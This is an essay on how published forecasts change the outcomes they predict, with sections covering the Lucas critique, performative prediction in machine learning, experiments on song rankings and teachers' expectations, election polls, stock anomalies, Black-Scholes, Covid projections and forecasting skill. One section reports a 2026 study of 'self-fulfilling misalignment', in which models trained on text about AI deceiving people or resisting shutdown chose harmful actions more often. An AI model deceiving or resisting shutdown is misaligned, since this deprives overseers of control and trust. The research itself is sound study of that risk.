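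Lucas attributed the temporary gain to sellers' limited information about prices. A potter who gets a higher price for her pots can't tell whether people want more pots or all prices are rising, so she makes more in case demand for pots has risen. If she already expected all prices to rise by 6%, she doesn't take a 6% rise in the price of her pots as a sign of higher demand, and she makes no more than usual.

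The strength of the relation can change as well as its position. In Lucas's model, the response of output to unexpected inflation is proportional to

τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where τ² measures how much the prices of individual goods vary around the general price level and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If σ² then triples, it falls to one quarter, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually means inflation. So a government that exploited the relation in an erratic way would also weaken it.

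The statisticians' forecast can affect people who never read it, because the government acts on it and people react to what the government does. Lucas still thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy if the government followed a fixed rule that everyone understood. He wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

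Lucas's argument also applies to performative prediction. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to a model, whereas related theories start from what people want. Lucas would have preferred the second approach, since a loan applicant's wish to get a loan may last longer than any one way of improving her score.

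### Was Lucas right about the 1970s?

In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States, and many economists saw this as proof that Lucas was right. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues describe how most of the economists he had criticised accepted his logic but doubted the effect was large enough to matter. Alan Blinder called the criticism "absolutely correct" and compared it to the many other statistical problems that economists know about and work around.

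Blinder then tested whether people had changed how they formed expectations. If they had, the relation between current and past inflation should have changed too, but he found no significant change in American data from 1955 to 1987. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found a break in the growth of the money supply in 1967, which suggested a change of policy, but no matching break in their equation for inflation. Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein, who ran large forecasting models, blamed the rise in food and oil prices. When they added such price rises to their models, the models produced high inflation and high unemployment together.

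Lucas was not persuaded, and wrote to another critic, Stanley Fischer, that there was a "mountain of evidence" for his view. Fischer replied that it consisted of examples, not empirical demonstrations. Lucas also argued, correctly, that other faults in the models were not evidence against the one he had identified. But the oil shocks weaken the case for treating the 1970s as proof of his theory, because they are another possible explanation for the same failures.

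A cleaner test of Lucas's claim comes from a sharp change of policy in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began a determined attempt to reduce inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little sign that this directly changed the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. People may not have believed the new policy would last, a reply Bennett McCallum made to tests of this kind. But that reply makes Lucas's claim hard to test unless someone can measure what people believed.

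Blanchard found a substantial change in the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One would expect to see a change there first, because a lender who fixes an interest rate for ten years has to think immediately about what the central bank will do over those years, while many wages depend on earlier agreements.

The strongest evidence for Lucas comes from much longer records. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied Britain from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, mainly when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the post-war system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. The later shift conflicts with Blinder's finding that nothing significant changed. But even this evidence shows only two major shifts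 in more than a century, so a forecaster could have used the same wage equation for decades before finding it badly wrong.

### News, or the forecast's own effect?

Forecasters also revise for reasons unrelated to their influence. A weather forecaster changes her forecast for Saturday because new satellite readings arrive on Thursday, and she would have had to change it even if she had told nobody about it.

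Fybish and Susnjak make the same distinction for machine learning. A hospital's data can change for an external reason, such as its patients growing older on average, or because of the model itself, as when patients start to arrive at different times because the hospital has introduced a system for deciding who needs urgent care. Lucas similarly qualified his own theory, noting that some of the drift in economic equations comes from new technology rather than changed expectations.

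The distinction matters because the same error can require different corrections. Suppose the potato office has reached the fixed point in the weak-reaction case. It publishes 100, and the price is 110. If a drought caused the difference, the office should publish 100 again next year. If it publishes 110 instead, farmers will plant too much, and in normal weather the price will be 95. The office will then make several years of corrections that it could have avoided by publishing 100 again.

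But suppose there was no drought, and farmers have stopped trusting the office and now expect a price of 80 whatever it forecasts. They plant less, the price is 110, and it will be 110 again next year. In this case the office should revise its forecast to 110. The office can't tell from the price alone which of these happened, so it has to check how much farmers planted.

People can't investigate every error in a large stream of data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore treats detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions as a separate problem.

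A forecast may keep influencing events after revisions end. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of deploying a model from the effect of replacing it with a retrained one. For a stable model, the effect of retraining is close to zero, but the effect of deploying it may be large. If a bank's high interest rates cause exactly the number of defaults that its model predicts, retraining will leave the model unchanged, even though many of those borrowers would have repaid a loan at a lower rate.

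### Should forecasters aim for equilibrium?

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of applied work in government to argue that searching for a stable model is a mistake. They argue that the right response to performativity is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". In one of their examples, a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases to work on first. The scores affect which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so which cases become strong. The office's staff, rules and aims also change, so De Unánue and Sobrino think the best model changes while people are looking for it.

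De Unánue and Sobrino recommend comparing a model with what the institution does now. In a project to reduce the number of people jailed before trial, for example, researchers compared their model with the rule court services already used. De Unánue and Sobrino also want officials, not technicians, to choose a model's aims and reconsider them regularly, and they think a single audit before a model comes into use is not enough.

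Perdomo and colleagues say that retraining leads to an equilibrium under the right conditions, although people usually treat it as an endless chase after a moving target. Researchers have also answered some of the practical complaints. Brown and colleagues' version of the theory allows for slow reactions. Xue and Sun, whose work Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, choose a model that performs as well as possible in the worst case among many reactions close to the one they have estimated. This protects an institution as long as it hasn't misjudged people's reactions too badly.

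De Unánue and Sobrino ask how anyone can evaluate a model whose use changes the data. They answer that institutions should combine performative stability with continuous monitoring. They therefore still use equilibrium as something to check the model against, but they don't stop working on the model once it gets there.

How accurate the forecasts are depends on how quickly the corrections converge compared with how quickly the reaction changes. With the weak reaction, the potato office starts 40 dollars away from the fixed point and is within two dollars of it after five corrections. If farmers change how they use forecasts once in thirty years, the office will be nearly right most of the time. If they change every two years, it will seldom be close, and it would do better to watch what farmers are planting than to wait for its forecasts to settle.

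The argument for continuous engagement is harder to rebut when it concerns what forecasts do to people. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes people who welcome a forecast's influence if its effects are good from people who want to correct for that influence. Khosrowi finds both positions unsatisfactory, because forecasters who choose a model for its effects may lose their credibility, and forecasters who only correct for its influence may miss a chance to do good. The bank with the stable model has this problem. Because its predictions are accurate, prediction errors will never give it a reason to lower its interest rates, so someone has to decide that the defaults are worth preventing.

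## How large is the effect in practice?

The best way to measure a forecast's influence is to choose at random who receives it, as with the districts that were sent the wheat forecast. A change in the law can work nearly as well if it keeps a forecast from one group for reasons unrelated to how that group would have behaved. Comparing events before and after publication is weaker because many other things change over the same period.

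The most important effects tend to be the worst measured, because researchers can't randomly assign epidemic projections to countries the way they can randomly mislead people about the popularity of songs.

### Songs with false rankings

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts built an online music market to find out whether false popularity would become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes how 12,207 people listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once the songs had built up real counts, Salganik and Watts reversed the ranking for some later visitors, so that the most popular song appeared with the lowest count and the least popular with the highest. Other visitors still saw the true counts.

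For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. The false counts also led people who saw them to download fewer songs in total.

An example with invented numbers shows why only the best songs would recover. Suppose that of every 100 visitors, 40 listen to the song at the top of the list and 10 listen to the song at the bottom. The top song is poor, and only one in ten listeners downloads it, so it gains 4 downloads. If half of the bottom song's listeners download it, it gains 5, one more than the top song, and would need 10,000 visitors to make up a gap of 100 downloads. If only three in ten download it, it gains 3 and falls further behind, although it is three times as appealing as the top song.

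*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes the same possibility more generally. Many people may follow the crowd, but if enough others choose the best option, their choices give later people a reason to choose it too.

Visitors were randomly assigned to see the false counts, so this is very good evidence that the counts caused the difference. The main weakness is that Salganik and Watts ran only a few markets. Each visitor influences the next, so thousands of visitors to one market give only one independent result. The songs were also free and unfamiliar, and a false ranking would probably do less for a singer whom listeners already knew.

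### What teachers expect of pupils

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson ran the most famous experiment on self-fulfilling predictions, described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They gave the pupils of a Californian elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children about to make rapid progress. They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had actually chosen at random.

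A year later, the named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4. The difference of 3.8 points came mostly from the two youngest grades. Named first-graders gained about 15 points more than their classmates and named second-graders about 10 more, while older pupils showed no clear benefit.

Only 19 of the named children were in those two grades, and the test was poorly suited to young children. The psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that on one part of it, a class of first-graders had started with an average IQ below 60, which would mean that most of an ordinary class had serious learning difficulties. If the first scores were that inaccurate, a large gain may only show that the second scores were more accurate.

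Later experiments found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 of them in 1984 and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is less than two IQ points. The effect was larger when teachers received the false prediction before they knew the class, and almost vanished when they had known the children for more than two weeks. Teachers who had their own evidence apparently gave little weight to the experimenters' list.

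Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the debate over teachers' expectations in 2005 and concluded that these expectations do fulfil themselves, but that the effects are usually small and tend to fade rather than build up over the years. Effects may be larger for pupils from groups that face prejudice. They also found that teachers' predictions match pupils' later results mainly because the predictions are accurate, so a researcher who attributed the whole match to teachers' influence would greatly exaggerate that influence.

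An effect of two points is also small beside the ordinary error in forecasting a child's score. Schoolchildren's scores a year apart usually have a correlation of about 0.8, so a forecast based on this year's score will typically miss next year's by about nine points. Someone forecasting one child's IQ can therefore ignore the teacher's expectations. An education minister might still care about them, because two points for every child in a country would be a large gain.

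### Text that describes AI misbehaving

Language models learn from large collections of text, including predictions that AI systems will deceive people or resist being shut down. Some researchers worry that these predictions help to bring about what they describe, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different text, then asked them to choose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the figure to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehaved raised it to 51%, and adding documents in which they behaved well cut it to 9%. On questions that the added documents didn't cover, extra text about misbehaviour made no difference,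 while text about good behaviour still helped a great deal. After further training in helpfulness and safety, the model with the extra misbehaviour text even did better than the ordinary one. These results are good evidence that text about AI affects how models behave, but only weak evidence that more gloomy text makes them worse. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and many of their documents were stories and reports rather than forecasts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied a related question in an artificial setting and found that more bad examples early in training made the effects of later bad training spread further to other tasks, but these examples weren't predictions either.

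### Do election forecasts change elections?

Election forecasters publish both a candidate's expected vote share and their chance of winning, which are easy to confuse. If forecasters expect Smith to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two points, Smith's chance of winning is about 84%. Voters may think the race is close if they see "52%" but decided if they see "84%", although both figures come from the same forecast.

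In one test of the difference, which covered three public policies, experimenters randomly assigned people in a diverse national sample to learn either how much support a policy had in polls or how likely it was to pass. The polls changed people's own attitudes to the policies, while the probabilities had no effect. Low public support made people like a policy less, but high support didn't make them like it more.

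Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reached a different conclusion about probabilities in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In their experiments, probabilities made people more certain about who would win, confused many of them, and reduced turnout in a game where voting cost players money. They also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted.

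These two results are compatible, because people who see a probability could keep the same opinions and still decide that voting isn't worth the trouble. But people may not treat a real election like a game with a small price for voting. The 2016 survey can't settle this, since people who care little about politics may both misjudge a race and stay at home.

In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber and colleagues tested whether polls affect turnout in real elections. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, they showed some voters polls that suggested a close race and others polls that suggested a comfortable lead. The polls changed how close people thought the race was but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. These experiments are stronger evidence about ordinary elections than a game is, because they measured whether people actually voted.

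The largest measured effect comes from France. Until a reform in 2005, some overseas territories voted after exit polls on the mainland had already made the result public. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared turnout before and after the reform in a 2015 paper. They estimated that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. The comparison is fairly convincing because the reform affected only some territories. But an exit poll published after the mainland has voted is close to a final result, so an ordinary forecast a week before an election should have a much smaller effect.

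Even a large fall in turnout may hardly affect who wins, because a forecast changes the result mainly by affecting one side more than the other. Suppose a territory has 10,000 voters, of whom 5,200 prefer Smith and 4,800 prefer Jones, and 60% of each group would normally vote. Smith would get 52% of the vote. If news of Smith's lead lowers turnout by 12 points among Smith's supporters and 10 points among Jones's, Smith gets 2,496 votes and Jones 2,400. Turnout falls by about 11 points, but Smith still wins with 51%, only about one point less.

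### Bets that change what people are betting on

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and their prices work as published forecasts. If a bet that pays one dollar when an event happens costs 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. These markets also give people a financial reason to influence the outcome.

In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, told investors on a conference call that he had been following bets on which words the company would use. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3" to make sure they were said before the call ended. People had bet about $84,000 on the question. The cause is unusually clear because Armstrong explained why he was doing it. But he was reacting to the existence of the bets, and he would presumably have read out the same list whether the market put the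 chance of each word at 20% or 80%.

People can also try to change the record that settles a bet. In November 2025, the prediction market Polymarket was using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, to settle some bets on Russian advances in Ukraine. Around the time one bet was due to be settled, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. The institute later called the edit unauthorised. Even if a bettor made the edit, it did not move the front line.

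Armstrong could decide the result by himself, at no cost, in a few seconds. A bettor who wanted to swing a national election would have to influence many thousands of people, and few bets are large enough to pay for that.

### Stock patterns that fade after publication

Finance researchers have found many patterns, known as anomalies, that would have helped investors predict which shares would do better than others. For example, shares that have risen over the past year have tended to keep rising for some months. Once researchers publish such a pattern, investors who trade on it can shrink it, as with the January rise in share prices.

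McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect for 97 patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of shares it favoured and betting against the fifth it disfavoured. They compared these earnings across three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the years between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

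The middle period helps separate the effect of publication from the effect of luck, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do. Researchers publish the patterns that look strongest, and some of these look strong only by luck, so returns should fall even if nobody reads the research. The average return was 0.58% a month in the original period. It was 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between these two declines, 32% of the original return, to investors who learned from the published papers. They regard this as a minimum, because some investors read drafts before publication.

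Other evidence fits their explanation. After publication, people traded the affected shares more and bet more heavily against those with low predicted returns. Returns also fell less for patterns that were expensive to trade on, which investors would have had more trouble profiting from.

This evidence is weakened by changes in trading at about the same time. On average, the original data ended in about 2000. American exchanges began to quote prices in decimals in 2001, and fast computers soon made trading much cheaper. When economists later allowed for a general drop in returns after 2004, that drop equalled 57% of the original return. For most patterns, the end of the original study then accounted for only another 3%, with a far larger margin of error.

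The same economists searched 29,000 accounting ratios and picked out thousands that had predicted returns in the past, whether or not anyone had a theory about them. The returns these ratios predicted fell by about half in later years, much as they did for the published patterns. This is evidence against publication causing most of the decline, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because investors who learn about one pattern may trade on similar ratios. McLean and Pontiff also still found a decline after publication when they adjusted for changes over time in several ways.

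Better statistics may not settle the dispute. The monthly return on a typical pattern varies by about 3.5 percentage points, so a five-year average has a standard error of 0.45 points. This error is nearly as large as the average return McLean and Pontiff started with, so nobody can tell when a particular pattern began to fade.

Comparing countries can help separate the causes, because investors elsewhere can read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading stop investors elsewhere from acting on the research. If so, publication weakens an anomaly only where investors can easily trade on it. But the result also fits the view that changes in American trading caused most of the decline.

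Chen and Welch (2026) give the most recent figures in *What Useful Alphas?* They calculated the median monthly return across about 200 published patterns before and after the end of 2005, with and without the smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade in large amounts.

| Period | All companies | Without the smallest companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

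Trading costs would wipe out a return of 0.07% a month. The differences between patterns in that group were also almost exactly as large as chance alone would produce, so even the patterns that still seemed to work probably did so mostly by chance.

Chen and Welch name both publication and cheaper trading as causes, but comparing two periods can't separate their effects. The patterns have clearly lost most of their value for large investors. Publication may have caused anywhere from very little of the original loss to a third of it or more.

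### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

A theory of prices can also move prices closer to what it predicts. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of an option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The formula uses the current share price, the fixed price, the time left until the option expires, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price tends to move.

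Suppose a share costs $100 and an option gives the right to buy it for $100 in a year. If interest rates are zero and volatility is 20%, the Black-Scholes formula values the option at $7.97. A trader who believes the formula will buy the option at $7 and sell it at $9. If enough traders do this, the price moves towards $7.97.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied how this happened at the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. In a 2003 paper that drew on interviews with people who had worked there, they reported that prices at first differed considerably from those the formula gave and later fit them well. By then traders were using the formula every day, having started with printed sheets of its prices. De Unánue and Sobrino call this the "canonical demonstration" of a model that "made itself true".

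The formula fit prices less well after the stock market crash of October 1987. It implies that all options on the same share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility. Since the crash, options that protect their owners against a large fall in prices have usually had a higher implied volatility than the rest. Traders had learned that it was worth insuring against sudden crashes, which the formula leaves out.

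MacKenzie later distinguished three claims that this history could support. As De Unánue and Sobrino describe them, people use a model, its use changes what they do, and this makes the world more like the model. The interviews are good evidence for the first two claims. The third is harder to prove because there was no similar exchange where traders lacked the formula. Trading also became cheaper and borrowing easier over the same years. The formula assumes that neither faces obstacles, so prices might have moved towards the ones it gives anyway. Traders might also have found similar prices by trial and error.

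### Did the Covid-19 projections change the epidemic?

On 16 March 2020, a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid-19. The report projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. In *How models change the world*, the philosopher Lucie White describes how the British government reversed its policy in the following days and introduced restrictions.

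White's account draws on a paper she wrote with three colleagues, *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen et al., 2021). The paper argues that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individuals' choices. In their view, such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but a model can also succeed by changing the epidemic's course. They describe how the model could have had these effects but don't estimate their size.

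Timing alone isn't enough to estimate the effect of the Imperial projections. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that Britain and the United States took major national action after the projections, but also after signs of the epidemic were widespread. Ministers could see what was happening in Italian hospitals, and they might have imposed the same restrictions a few days later without any report from Imperial.

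The size of the effect depends on how many days earlier the report led the government to act, which nobody can measure. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that acts a week earlier faces a quarter as many infections when it starts. Even one day's delay means about 22% more. So the report may have prevented most of the deaths in the first wave if it brought the restrictions forward by a week, but hardly any if the government was about to act anyway.

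The projection of 510,000 deaths was a conditional prediction about what would happen if people did nothing, so the lower actual toll doesn't show that it was wrong. Critics who compared the two numbers were treating the projection as a prophecy.

People's reaction to the epidemic itself is easier to measure. In a 2021 paper, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of this. People who stayed away without being ordered to may have been reacting to deaths nearby or news from abroad, and perhaps also to published projections, but the phone data can't separate these reasons.

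Many modellers left such reactions out. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of 276 studies that modelled measures against Covid-19, of which only 38% tried to include human behaviour. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* reports that only one of the models used to forecast Covid deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* reports that such changes made forecasts less accurate.

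It is less clear how much the more realistic models helped. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* cites another review, in which 68% of the studies that did model people's reactions fitted their models to real data, but only 25% compared their forecasts with what happened next.

### Where the effect is large enough to matter

The grades in this table apply to the evidence that the prediction, ranking or formula caused the change, not to the size of the change.

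| Case | Size of the change | Evidence of cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False song rankings | Became real for most songs, but not for the best | Strong, though from few markets |
| False predictions about pupils | Less than two IQ points on average | Strong |
| Polls before elections for governor | Little or no change in turnout | Strong |
| Exit polls in French overseas territories | Turnout about 11 points lower | Fairly strong |
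| Bets on the Coinbase call | Complete, for the words Armstrong added | Strong, but for a single event |
| Published stock patterns | Up to a third of the return or more | Moderate and disputed |
| The Black–Scholes formula | Prices fitted it well for some years | Weak as to size |
| The Imperial College projections | Unknown, possibly very large | Weak as to size |

The effect can be large enough to decide the outcome when one person or a small group controls that outcome and acts on the forecast. Armstrong did so harmlessly, but doctors can be in the same position. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate how likely a patient is to die. If the risk looks very high, doctors may stop life-saving treatment and give only supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted. Hospital records can't show how many of these patients would have lived with treatment, because few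 patients with the same score continued it. The model could therefore look accurate even if its forecasts had caused some of the deaths.

Large effects are also possible when each person's reaction influences the next person's, as in the music market. The effect there depended on how much people knew for themselves. Listeners who heard an excellent song could tell that its low ranking was wrong, just as teachers who knew their pupils could ignore the experimenters' list. Depositors usually can't check a rumour about their bank, so experiments with songs and pupils may understate the damage such a rumour can do.

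When people have reasons other than the forecast for what they do, the forecast's effect may be smaller than its ordinary error. The pollster who allowed for a bandwagon effect had to publish 52.5% instead of 52% to be right. Opinion polls often miss by two points or more, so nobody could have told from the result whether she had made the correction.

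## What can still be forecast about societies, and how far ahead?

Publishing a forecast often changes the outcome by less than the forecast's ordinary error. What people can usefully forecast about a society therefore depends on how large that error is and how fast it grows as they look further ahead. Popper did not rule out such forecasts, because he never denied that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

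### Small reforms as experiments

Popper wanted governments to use conditional predictions in what he called piecemeal social engineering. Reformers would change one institution at a time, say what result they expect, compare it with the actual result and adjust the reform.

Suppose a city wants fewer pupils to miss school. It offers free breakfasts in ten schools and predicts that absences there will fall by a fifth within a year, compared with ten similar schools. If they don't, the city has lost little and learned something. If it changed breakfasts, bus times, class sizes and exams everywhere at once, nobody could tell which changes helped and which did harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, this was one of Popper's main objections to "utopian" planning, which tries to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. Such planners meet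 so many unexpected consequences that they end up improvising, which he called "unplanned planning".

Some decisions can't be made this way. A country can't try out a new currency on a small scale, and a tutoring scheme that works with twenty excellent tutors may fail when the government has to hire twenty thousand. It can also be hard to tell whether a plan is piecemeal. When Popper wrote his political books, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

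People predict one another all the time, as Vaden Masrani points out in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* A tenant who stops paying rent, for example, can expect an angry landlord. This prediction is better than a guess because people have long experience of landlords. Masrani was replying to the view, held by some of Popper's admirers, that Popper ruled out even modest predictions about people. One of them, the science writer Brett Hall, asserted in 2023 that all predictions about people are prophecies. Masrani also argued that if every such prediction had to be wrong, one could be right by predicting the opposite, but this proves only that some predictions come true, which lucky guesses do too.

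Masrani's example of a forecast that Popper would allow comes from Javier Milei, an economist who became president of Argentina in December 2023. Milei had written that if the government lifted its currency controls, inflation would rise to 150% in a good case and about 450% in a bad one, unless confidence surged and made people want to hold more money. Masrani contrasts this with Milei's undated forecast of a technological "singularity" that will end scarcity.

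The inflation forecast gives figures, but it is conditional, so it can be tested only as precisely as its condition is defined. Milei's government lifted most of the controls on individuals in April 2025, and yearly inflation kept falling, from about 47% that month to about 31% at the end of the year. Either the forecast was wrong or confidence had surged. To know which, one would have to decide beforehand how large a surge counts as very strong.

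### Predicting a pattern without its details

Popper's friend Friedrich Hayek thought that social scientists could often make what he called pattern predictions, which give the general character of an outcome but not its details. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he imagined a ball game between players of about equal skill. Anyone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts, so nobody can predict it scientifically. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon tell which one the teams are playing, and what they are likely to do and not do.

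Life insurers don't need facts about individuals because they only need to know how often people die. Hayek thought this method fails for markets, where the outcome also depends on how people and firms are connected. Suppose a town has a hundred bakeries and one mill that supplies them all. People would hardly notice if a flood closed one bakery, but they would have no bread if it closed the mill, even though each flood closes one business out of 101.

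An economist can therefore predict that if a government holds rents well below what tenants would pay, people will queue for flats. She can't say what rent would end the queue in each street, because that depends on facts scattered among thousands of landlords and tenants. Hayek noted that sixteenth-century Spanish scholars had already written that only God could know such a price.

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can still be false, and he made one himself. He argued that governments had been using inflation to keep unemployment down, and that high unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. In the early 1980s American inflation fell sharply and unemployment reached 10.8%, the highest since the 1930s. But the economists Hayek was attacking also expected unemployment to rise when a central bank raised interest rates so steeply. A less detailed prediction fits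 more theories, so its success supports each of them less.

Hayek attributed most of the difficulty of prediction to missing data. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, the philosopher Scott Scheall finds a second problem in Hayek's work: the theory itself may be incomplete. Someone predicting a game with perfect data on every player's muscles would still go wrong if she didn't know how a hostile crowd affects a tired team. Both problems would remain even if the forecast were kept secret.

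### Do experts beat simple rules?

From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events one, three or five years ahead. His book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that specialists struggled to beat both people from other fields and a simple rule that used past frequencies to forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The book became famous for the claim that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock has since said that it did not show this.

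Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports a defence of the experts by the economist Bryan Caplan. The questions were hard, and the few possible answers left out absurd ones, such as the economy growing by a million per cent next year, that random guessing could otherwise have produced. This makes the experts' results against chance less damning. But Collins thinks it is fairer to compare the experts with simple extrapolation, and they did badly in that comparison.

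Forecasters did better in a later tournament with shorter horizons. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran it from 2011 to 2015, with five teams and a control group answering hundreds of questions. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most of the events were between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would be between 10% and 90%.

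Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project's best members, or "superforecasters", were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary members at 100 days. So some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, at least for events less than a year away.

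Knowing a lot about society doesn't guarantee that kind of skill. In 2023 the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported on a tournament in which teams of social scientists forecast life satisfaction, political polarisation, prejudice and similar measures in the United States. The organisers gave them about three years of past data. In spring 2020, 86 teams submitted a forecast for each of the next twelve months, and six months later 120 teams forecast the rest of the period. On average, the teams' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming a measure would stay at its past average, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic before, came from several disciplines and used simple models.

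The pandemic made that year unusually hard to forecast, but the simple rules were tested on the same year. People's reactions to the forecasts can't explain the errors, because hardly anyone outside the tournament knew what the teams had predicted.

Language models are catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, published results from ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The superforecasters had an average Brier penalty of 0.081. The best language model had 0.101, which was already better than the typical score for a member of the public. Extending the trend, the institute estimated that the models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best models and the best people are now about equally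 good at such questions. A model can take in far more news than a person, but it can't use facts that nobody has recorded.

### Why individual lives are hard to predict

Researchers often hope that better data will overcome these limits. Matthew Salganik, who had run the music-market experiment, and a large group of colleagues tested this hope in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. They used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which had recorded 12,942 variables on 4,242 families between the child's birth and age nine. They gave 160 teams these data and the age-fifteen results for some of the families, and asked the teams to predict the results for the rest.

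There were six outcomes. Two concerned the child (school grades and perseverance), two the household (material hardship and eviction), and two the main carer (losing a job and taking part in job training). The organisers scored each prediction with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average for every family (the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89). A simple model with four variables, chosen by the organisers, did almost as well as the best entries.

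Nobody told the families what the teams had predicted, so no child could set out to prove a prediction wrong. The predictions erred because much can happen to a child between nine and fifteen, surveys leave out things that matter, and a few thousand families are too few for a computer to learn how thousands of variables combine. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

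A forecast for a group can be good even when predictions for individuals score low. If about 6% of similar families have been evicted in each of the last ten years, a city can plan its emergency housing without knowing which families will need it. Hayek's objection has little force in cases like this, unless something affects all the families together, such as the closure of the city's largest employer.

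### Twenty-five years ahead

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He and his colleagues later found some evidence in forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which they could not score until 2022 (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*).

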